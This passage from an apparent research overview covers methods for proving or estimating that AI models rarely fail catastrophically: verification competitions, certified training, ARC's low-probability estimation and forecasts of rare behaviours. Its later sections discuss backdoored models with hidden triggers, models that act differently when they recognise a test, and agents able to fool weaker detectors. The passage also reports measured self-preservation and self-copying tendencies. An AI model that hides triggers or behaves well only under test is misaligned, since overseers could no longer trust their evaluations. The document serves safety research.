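*Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the network at all. To classify an input x, the developer makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of that answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to x of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

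can then alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so if nearly all the copies of one get a certain answer, most copies of the other must get it too.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, this radius lets an attacker change every value by about 0.02, or change one value completely.

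De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that this certificate is only probabilistic. Developers have to estimate pA from samples. If 688 noisy copies all get the same answer, they can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99. Even with 100,000 unanimous copies, the certified radius rises only to about 1.9, so certifying a large radius takes a very large number of samples.

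Smoothing works on any network that is practical to run many times. However, the guarantee covers the network's vote over noisy copies of an input, not its answer to the clean input alone. The guarantee also depends on a meaningful measure of distance between inputs. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole page can leave it intact, so a guaranteed radius is much less informative for an agent that reads text.

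### What verifiers can prove today

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight entrants and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. A verifier called α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of these problems.

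| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings get the same label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | Plans roughly obey physical limits | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives changes of 1/255 per pixel value | 123 | 0 | 200 |
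| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one, some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its 18 problems the attacker may change only one pixel. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, and their designers had already cut layers to make them easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Language models are transformers too, and even Llama-2-7B-chat, which is small by current standards, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

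The sentence classifiers come closest to the kind of filter that Redwood and Anthropic trained. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with one hidden layer decides whether, for instance, the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proofs cover only the small network, and they do not cover rewordings that the language model places outside the region the developers chose.

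Nearly all of the image problems concern tiny changes to a single picture, so a proof about one picture of a sloth doesn't cover another. The drone problems are closer to what an agent would need because they cover whole regions of possible states, but the drone network has only six inputs.

Memory also limits formal verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard tools must hold both the network's weights and their intermediate calculations on a single graphics processor. When they divided both between two processors, peak memory halved but the bounds loosened, by more than 700 units on the deepest network they tested. Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged and saved 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks.

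Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Errors in proofs are hard to spot. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the test's designers had removed most images with a known counterexample, so the test would rarely expose a false proof. Rounding adds further doubt because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which real networks don't use.

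The competition doesn't yet require tools to output a proof that another program can check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Such proofs would let people rely on a verifier's results without trusting its code, which will matter more as AI systems write the verifiers. Two researchers produced the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It received no penalties.

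### Training a model to be provable

Christiano points out that developers can train a model so that proofs about it are easy to find, instead of trying to verify a finished model.

Adversarial training doesn't achieve this, because it lowers the loss on the worst input that an attack finds, and that loss may be well below the true worst loss. *Certified training* lowers an upper bound on the worst loss, usually computed from interval bounds. This produces models that are easy to verify but less accurate, so recent methods mix the two losses. De Palma adds a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network. A student of the same design learns to match the teacher's internal features even when an attacker alters the image. The table shows one such pair on small colour photographs, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value.

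| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |

The last column covers the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes of verification each. The teacher withstood the attacks on most images, but the verifier could prove robustness for almost none of them, so a model can apparently be robust even when no one can show that it is.

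Most of the student's certified accuracy came from the certified training, which reached an average of 63.5% without a teacher and 64.4% with one. The teacher mainly raised ordinary accuracy, from 79.8% to 81.6%.

This is encouraging for iterated amplification, because it shows that distillation can produce a model with a certificate that its teacher lacks. The certified model loses about seven percentage points of ordinary accuracy, or 23 points if the certificate must hold against an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255. Developers of a capable agent would be reluctant to give up that much accuracy, and a rival who skipped the certificate would have the better product.

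A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained for verification. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts to verify six such networks.

### "No catastrophe" has no formula

All of these properties are easy to write down. If φᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for label i, and t is the right label, the specification is

φᵢ(x) − φₜ(x) ≤ 0 for every wrong label i and every x in S.

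For an agent M, the corresponding statement would be

c(x, M(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S,

where c is positive if the action M(x) is a catastrophe in situation x. Nobody can write c. Whether a bank transfer is a catastrophe depends on who asked for it, what it pays for and who else relies on the money. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and suggested that future systems would have to learn part of the specification from human feedback.

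Developers could prove narrower properties, for instance that an agent never sends a transfer above a certain amount. Such limits are useful, but ordinary software can enforce them more simply, and a malign agent could do harm in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

Rohin Shah thought that without a specification, verification could be used only in combination with other methods. Christiano agreed that, at first sight, the missing specification seems harder to fix than the difficulty of finding proofs. He proposed three ways around it but considered none of them satisfactory alone.

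### A slow model of the overseer as the specification

In iterated amplification, the overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe. The overseer is partly human, so a verifier can't analyse it directly. Developers could instead train a network to predict the overseer's judgements and use that network as c.

The predictor might be wrong too, so this seems only to move the problem. Christiano answers that the predictor can be extremely slow, because it runs while the developers verify the agent and doesn't have to run in deployment. They can therefore spend far more computation on making it reliable. Verification would then use this slow, reliable model to produce a fast, reliable one.

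Verifiers already handle specifications that contain a learned judge. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from each picture. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. The largest pair of networks has 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12.

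But each proof shows only that the second network agrees on every input in S, and that network can be wrong. If it mistakes a smudge for a distant car, the verifier will certify a generator that draws smudges. A slow model of the overseer would have the same weakness, and training an agent until it passes verification could make this worse, just as training against an interpretability tool can.

### Carrying a trusted model through the rounds

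Amplification might supply a better judge. Suppose that the developers have a trusted model T(0) of how the human answers simple questions. They could then proceed as follows:

1. Build Amplify(T(0)), which consists of many calls to T(0). It contains no human, so it has a complete mathematical description.
2. Train a fast model to do what Amplify(T(0)) does.
3. Prove that the fast model meets the standard that Amplify(T(0)) sets, on every input in S.
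4. Call the fast model T(1), and repeat.

This would justify the inductive step from one safe model to the next. Developers would have to trust something without proof only at the start. Christiano suggests limiting T(0) to a narrow range of questions or making it a weak model, since worst-case guarantees should be easier for either. He also considers dropping the human and starting from a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

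In step 3, the developers have to prove more than good behaviour, because T(1) will be part of the next judge. They would need to prove that T(1)'s judgements agree with those of Amplify(T(0)), and in practice the agreement would be approximate.

Small disagreements can add up. As an invented example, let e(k) be the largest error in the judgements of T(k), and suppose that each round doubles the error it inherits and adds a new error ε:

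e(k+1) = 2e(k) + ε, with e(0) = 0.

After ten rounds,

e(10) = (2¹⁰ − 1)ε = 1,023ε.

To keep the final error below 1%, the developers would have to prove agreement to within about one part in 100,000 in every round. If each round multiplied the inherited error by ten, the total would be about 1.1 billion times ε. If it instead halved the error, the total would never exceed 2ε. The scheme therefore depends on whether combining copies corrects their errors or multiplies them, which is the problem reliability amplification is meant to solve.

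A certificate for T(1) also covers only the inputs in S, but the next overseer will send T(1) whatever subquestions come up. The certificate doesn't apply to subquestions outside S, and even one of these could undermine the judgement that depends on it. The developers would have to make S large enough to include every subquestion that any later overseer might ask, or prove that no overseer will ask one outside it.

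### How much would the proof cost?

Shah accepted that verification might in theory carry a guarantee from one model to the next, but he expected this to take a lot of resources. Most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification. An amplified overseer is slow, so verifiers could consult it on relatively few inputs and would have to extend its judgements to all the others. Shah's intuition was that a worst-case guarantee needs orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that this ratio grows as the environment becomes more complex.

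Christiano replied that the specification takes only somewhat more computation than the model, so it should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. That may be optimistic for a large tree. If the overseer calls the trusted model a thousand times, a verifier that analyses the whole tree at once has to analyse a computation a thousand times as large as one call, and in the worst case the verifier's running time grows exponentially with size. It would help if the verifier could prove something about the trusted model once and reuse the result at every call.

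Christiano also doubted that the ratio of queries is always so bad. If the task is hard and takes up almost all of the model's capacity, verifying an "easy" property might add little to the computation needed for training. A property is easy in this sense if a random model has it, or if some model close to any given model has it. Shah agreed that his own intuition didn't always hold and so wasn't a clear obstruction.

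The two-neuron network shows how *slack*, a margin between what the model does and what the specification allows, makes proofs simpler. For the same network, interval bounds prove a limit of 5 in three lines, while a limit of 3 requires sloping linear bounds and a limit of 2.5 requires a separate argument for each case.

Avoiding malign behaviour might be an easy property in Christiano's sense, because a random network doesn't competently pursue any goal, including a harmful one. But much of what makes a capable agent useful also makes it dangerous. An agent that manages payments must be able to send money, and telling a good payment from a catastrophic one may require fine judgement, with little slack. Developers could create more slack by telling the agent to refuse anything doubtful, but that makes it less useful.

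Image classifiers are a cautionary example because it has been hard to make them both accurate and robust to small changes in their input. Robustness alone is easy, since a network that labels every image "cat" never changes its answer. After years of work, provably robust networks still lag behind adversarially trained ones, perhaps because robustness has little slack near the boundary between two labels. Nobody has measured how much slack "no malign behaviour" would have.

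### Proof without a specification

Christiano's remaining suggestion starts from the relationship between attacks and proofs. The direct way to prove that no attack exists is to list every input and show that the model behaves well on each. The list is exponentially long, which also shows why the adversary's job is exponentially hard. In optimisation terms, searching for an attack is the *primal* problem, and searching for a proof that none exists is its *dual*.

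A proof method shortens the list by giving the adversary extra attacks that no real input could carry out. If the adversary fails even with these attacks, it would also fail without them.

Interval bounds work this way. They let the adversary set h₁ and h₂ separately, so it sets both to 2 and reaches y = 4, although no input does that. To get a tighter bound, the developer can charge the adversary for inconsistency. Let it claim any values z₁ and z₂ between −2 and 2 for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, but add a charge at a price λ:

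ζ(λ) = max [ ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + λ(x₁ + x₂ − z₁) + λ(x₁ − x₂ − z₂) ].

If the claims are true, both penalties are zero and the adversary's objective equals the real value of y. So ζ(λ) can't be lower than the true maximum for any λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the interval bound of 4, λ = ½ gives 3, the same as the sloping lines, and λ = 1 gives 6, which is worse than the interval bound. The value λ = ½ is a complete certificate that y never exceeds 3, and anyone can check it with a little arithmetic.

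In larger networks, the bound depends on a dual variable for every connection between layers, and finding good values takes work. Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network to propose them. The second network doesn't have to be trustworthy, because bad values can make the bound loose but not false. An overseer in iterated amplification could likewise search for proofs without having to be trusted. Even a malign overseer couldn't get a false certificate past a correct checker, though it could pretend not to find a true one.

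This still assumes a formula for what the adversary is trying to achieve. Christiano proposes a method that doesn't need one. The developers would take a judge that recognises catastrophes, extend it to judge the impossible attacks too, and train an adversary against the extended judge. This adversary closely resembles the one in relaxed adversarial training, which only has to describe a dangerous situation.

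The kind of impossible attack depends on the kind of proof:

- In first-order logic, the adversary may describe any imaginary world that obeys the axioms and contains an attack.
- In some proofs by linear programming, it attacks a particular extrapolation of the model.
- In *sum-of-squares* proofs, it supplies a "pseudodistribution", a set of probabilities that pass certain consistency checks but may not fit together.

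For example, a simple pseudodistribution can describe three yes-or-no facts where each pair differs 75% of the time. No real distribution can do this, because at most two of the three pairs can differ at once, so pairs can differ at most 67% of the time on average.

It's hard to see how an overseer would judge a transcript made of such facts. The overseer could look at any two of them and find nothing odd, but it would have no complete story to assess. If it called every such case a catastrophe, it would reject all models, and if it excused them all, the adversary would gain no extra power. Christiano says the result would have a subtle statistical interpretation and wouldn't be a traditional certificate. He presents the idea as a way of thinking about the problem and doesn't give an algorithm.

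### Compact proofs from interpretability

Understanding a model can also make proofs about it shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that put a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

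The obvious proof runs the model on every possible list. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. A shorter proof might show that the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it, while allowing for everything else the network does. The researchers found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The length of a proof could therefore be used to test an explanation of a network, which would help interpretability because a plausible explanation may be wrong.

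The main difficulty is allowing for the large amount of apparent noise in a network's weights that no explanation covers. Each piece is small, but a proof has to assume that all the pieces might push in the same harmful direction, so the bound loosens as they accumulate. Gross and colleagues identify these compounding errors as a key challenge. Larger models have more layers in which the errors can build up. Some researchers reply that proof is too demanding a standard and offer estimates instead.

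A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), extended the approach to a nonlinear layer in a network that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. That removed one restriction, but the networks are still tiny and their tasks have exact right answers. The original proofs also give only an average-case guarantee, since they concern accuracy over all lists. Applying the method to catastrophes would need a worst-case version and a specification.

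### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has a safety specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This may be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

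The world model lets developers write specifications about a system's effects on the world, which they can't do if they can describe only its inputs and outputs. For example, a model of how the body responds to insulin lets a developer express "the patient's blood sugar stays in the safe range" in numerical terms. The world model doesn't have to cover everything, but it should include every effect of the system that matters to the specification, and overestimate the possible effects where it can't be exact.

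The drone controller from the 2026 competition is a small example of this idea. The world model is a small network trained to imitate the physics of flight in two dimensions, the specification is stability, and the verifier is α,β-CROWN. All 80 problems have an answer. But the 68 proofs apply only to the modeled drone, so a controller proved stable may still crash the real one if the network mispredicts the effect of a gust of wind.

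Andrew Dickson presses this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that guarantees about the physical world can't be stronger than the models behind them. For the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered disease, he thinks the world is too complex to model well enough and its present state too hard to measure. Dalrymple's framework partly accounts for this, because it allows bounds on probability and requires cautious models. But a model cautious enough to include every way of causing a pandemic might rule out most useful work in biology.

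The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The plan was for AI systems to help experts build the world models and find the proofs, which would make the amount of work more manageable.

Under this framework, the overseer in iterated amplification could help write the world model and the specification instead of judging whether each action is a catastrophe. People could inspect both before any agent acted on them. This works best where the dangers are few and physical, as in running a power grid. A general assistant can also do harm by persuading people or gradually taking over their decisions, and a world model that covered those harms would have to predict how people think.

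## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

Developers who can't prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe might still show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. This aim is weaker than Christiano's, but it may be enough if the bound is as low as one failure per billion decisions.

### What clean tests can establish

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

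(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would require three billion tests without a failure. If a person needed one minute to check each result, the checking would take 25,000 working years, so it would have to be automated. One failure among the tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. The developers would presumably then fix the failure, but the fixed model would be a new one with no test record. Iterated amplification also produces a new model in every round, and each one would need its own three billion tests.

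The test inputs must also come from the distribution the model will meet in deployment. Even if Redwood's injury experiment had found no failures on its 100,033 ordinary snippets, the result would have supported an upper bound on the failure rate of only about one in 33,000, and only for stories like those.

### Estimating without waiting for a failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, wants to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal structure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that existing techniques depend on finding inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, but there may be far too many possible inputs to search.

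ARC calls the problem *low-probability estimation*. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small for random sampling. If the developers can afford a million samples, they will almost certainly see no failures whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

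Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model rating a particular token as the most likely next one. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and chose each token independently. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to measure the true probabilities, then picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The rarest targets came up only about four times, so their measured probabilities are rough. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model calls.

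They compared two approaches. The first, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more likely, then divides each hit by how much more likely the alteration made that input. Suppose the alteration makes every triggering input ten million times as likely, and 10% of the samples then produce the target. The estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸. One version of the method adjusts the probability of each token separately. Another moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter in combination.

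*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of a failure without having to find an input that triggers it. The main version records the model's final activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each into the part along a chosen direction and the remainder. Assuming the two parts vary independently, it pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target output. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

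The table gives each method's average loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
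| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. But its loss of 1.48 is what a method would score if all its estimates were about 11 times too high, and the models tested were tiny. The recombining method still did worse than importance sampling when given more samples, which suggests that its assumption of independence was limiting it.

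The scores also overstate every method's accuracy. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because the loss is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also tested a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If there are nine stages, ending with the event itself, and each has a 10% chance of being reached from the one before, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁹.

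When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombined activations could do better because they tend to overestimate. Overestimating the probability of a catastrophe is safer than underestimating it, although it may lead developers to reject a good model. The most dangerous error is an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gave for the rarest targets.

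Importance sampling, like adversarial search, fails when it can't find a triggering input. It would find none in a model with Redwood's hash trigger. An estimator that recognised the hash function could treat the hash's output as random and put the probability of 80 zero bits at 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴, without finding a triggering input. This is one reason *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) still considered methods that examine a model's internals more promising.

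### Heuristic arguments

The estimate for the hash function rests on a *heuristic argument*. In a heuristic argument, we make a best guess from the structure we have found so far, and assume that things are unrelated unless we know a reason they would be related. New information can overturn a heuristic argument but not a valid proof, which shows that its conclusion must be true.

In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ for direct sampling. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC believes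 that when a heuristic argument fails badly, there is a structural reason that a better argument could take into account.

Unexplained parts of the network loosened the bounds in the compact proofs. The presumption of independence also makes these parts easier to allow for. Suppose 10,000 parts each contribute an error of one unit. A proof must allow for a total error of 10,000 units, because the errors could all go the same way. If the errors are presumed to be unrelated and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is √10,000 = 100 units.

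An estimator can apply such reasoning one layer at a time. Take the two-neuron network from the discussion of verification, which computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

but let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables. Each sum inside a ReLU then has mean 0 and variance 2. After the ReLU, each neuron has mean 1/√π ≈ 0.56, so the average of y is about 1.13. Nobody had to run the network to find this.

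The probability that y exceeds 5 is harder to estimate. Using only the mean and variance of y, and treating y as normally distributed, gives an estimate of 0.05%. The true value is 0.64%, about 14 times higher, because large values of y are more common than a normal distribution predicts. A standard correction for skew raises the estimate to 0.36%. ARC's main method similarly passes means, variances and higher-order statistics, called *cumulants*, from layer to layer. Keeping more of them usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

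ARC also forbids its estimators to extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose an estimator checks 100 of a model's 2ⁿ possible inputs, the model outputs 1 on all of them, and nothing known about the model's structure explains this. If the default estimate for an untested input is zero, the estimate of the average output should be 100/2ⁿ, whereas ordinary sampling would give 1. This looks perverse, but ARC expects that a model which always outputs 1 would have a short explanation, which would correct the estimate. Under the same rule, good behaviour in tests is not enough for the estimator to predict good behaviour on other inputs.

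### What ARC has achieved so far

In 2025, ARC adopted a concrete goal, the *matching sampling principle*. For any network architecture, there should be an estimator that takes no longer than running n random samples and is at least as accurate as their average. The estimator may use an explanation of the network that is just as large as the network and that no person could understand.

An estimator that is only as accurate as sampling wouldn't be enough to estimate the probability of catastrophes. The typical error of n samples for an event of probability p is about √(p/n). With p = 10⁻⁹ and a million samples, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 30 times the probability. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit, but it hasn't shown this yet.

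Most of the results so far concern random mathematical objects. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several such problems, including how often a random point satisfies a list of random linear inequalities. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to simple fully connected networks with random weights. For wide enough networks, the estimator matched sampling's accuracy with substantially less computation, and it did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues also used it to train models. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms.

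A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it lacks the structure that would make a trained model dangerous. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one hidden layer and a trained output layer, but not a complete solution. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to describe learned structure to an estimator. The researcher would take continued failure on simple examples as a serious warning. ARC has also done little concrete work on real-world inputs or on defining the behaviour it would reward.

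ARC plans to watch a network during training and record structure as it forms. One reason is that someone could use cryptography to scramble a finished network so thoroughly that no one could learn more from its weights than from its inputs and outputs. Developers using iterated amplification train every model themselves, so they could watch the training. If building the explanation took as much computation as the training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Christiano has rejected a tenfold slowdown for iterated amplification, but a doubling might be acceptable.

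In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for trained networks isn't much harder than training them, and he gives that less than even odds. People can currently measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they can't predict the rate from how the model works. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

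### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures without trying to explain the model. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a refusal in one test may still have some small probability of getting a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. They measure this for each test query and extrapolate how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger deployment.

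Let p be a query's elicitation probability. The method gives the query a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Jones and colleagues assume that the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is large. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, predicts this for a broad class of distributions but not for all. They fit the trend to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

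Suppose that the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries halved the exponent. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10⁻² for the top 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top 1 in 100,000. A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answer, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that fails about a tenth of the time.

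The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly measured the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

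The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Longer tests improved accuracy, and when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

They also used two-option questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions to look for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability of the worst answer was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

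The researchers extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude and didn't test the method on deployments whose queries differed from the test queries. The method also works only if failures come in degrees. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a keyword that occurs in one query in ten million, the ten highest scores in a small test will come from ordinary queries and contain no information about the keyword. The method is therefore better suited to a model that occasionally gives in to a request than to one with a hidden condition for misbehaving.

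In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues also consider the randomness in a model's answers. They point out that safety evaluations usually look for inputs that cause harm and ignore rare bad outputs, which are bound to occur when a model receives billions of queries a day.

### Reducing a probability before anything fails

Adversarial training can't correct a failure until the adversary finds it. If developers had a good estimate of a model M's probability of catastrophe, and could compute how it changed with the weights, they could adjust the weights to lower the estimate. ARC would combine this with an adversary that changes the input distribution D to raise the estimate while the developers train M to reduce it.

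Wu and Hilton note that training a model to lower its estimated probability of failure amounts to ordinary adversarial training if the estimate comes from importance sampling, because that method works by finding inputs that cause the failure. Activation extrapolation would differ because it doesn't need to find such inputs. It could also strengthen Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, because an estimator could calculate the probability of failure from the model's weights instead of leaving the overseer to judge it.

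Training against an estimate could also exploit its errors, much as training against an interpretability tool can. In the example with three conditions, training might create a hidden connection between them, so that the true probability rose to one in a million while the estimate stayed at 10⁻¹⁸. ARC hopes to prevent this by updating the explanation throughout training to include each new connection.

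### Unknown inputs and imperfect detectors

Every estimate depends on the chosen input distribution, D. Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it sees that the year is 2032. If D contains only documents from earlier years, an estimate of zero could be correct but useless. Similarly, the hash trigger has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ on random inputs, but a much higher one if somebody knows a triggering input and wants to use it.

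Developers could choose a wide D that gives some probability to everything the model might meet. Suppose every input is at least c times as likely under D as in deployment. Then

failure rate in deployment ≤ (failure rate under D) / c.

If c is one in a thousand, a bound of 10⁻⁹ in deployment requires a rate of 10⁻¹² under D. A wide distribution also includes many strange inputs on which even an aligned model would make mistakes. Wu and Hilton would therefore count only catastrophes that a model couldn't cause by accident. It's also hard to know c for inputs nobody has thought of.

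The detector C must also be accurate. ARC suggests building it from a group of AI systems that investigate each output carefully, which resembles the overseer in iterated amplification. If the model is cleverer than the detector, it may learn to cause catastrophes that the detector doesn't recognise. A tiny estimate would then show only that the detector rarely flags an output. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless output in a million would also hide a true catastrophe rate near one in a billion.

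Finally, a model that can recognise a test may act differently when it has a real opportunity to do harm. Three billion clean tests would then bound only how often it misbehaves in tests, and a forecast from test queries would have the same flaw. An estimate from the model's internals could in principle cover real opportunities, because developers wouldn't have to stage one convincingly. But D would have to include those opportunities, and the developers would have to specify what one looks like to the model.

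## Would solving today's robustness problems prevent catastrophe?

Researchers can test the methods described so far only on current models. Suppose these methods worked so well that within a few years image classifiers, chatbots and coding agents hardly ever failed. The developers of a far more capable agent trained by iterated amplification would still have to decide how much of that success applied to their agent.

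### The case for one continuous problem

Pushmeet Kohli, who led research on robust machine learning at DeepMind, gave an optimistic answer in a 2019 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He described machine learning as a translation service that turns a description of the behaviour developers want, usually a set of examples, into a system that is supposed to behave that way. The description is always incomplete, so developers have to find out whether the system learned what they meant or only memorised what they showed it. Kohli thinks this problem is much the same for a photo classifier and an artificial general intelligence, and he called the fundamental near-term and long-term issues "quite similar".

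If he is right, ordinary commercial pressure will produce much of the robustness needed. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, compared this to bridge building, where nobody builds a bridge and leaves it to a separate specialist to stop it falling down. Kohli agreed, and added that a seat belt matters far more on a drive around the world than on a one-kilometre trip. A company that expects people to use its model billions of times has the same reason to care about rare failures, even if it never thinks about the distant future.

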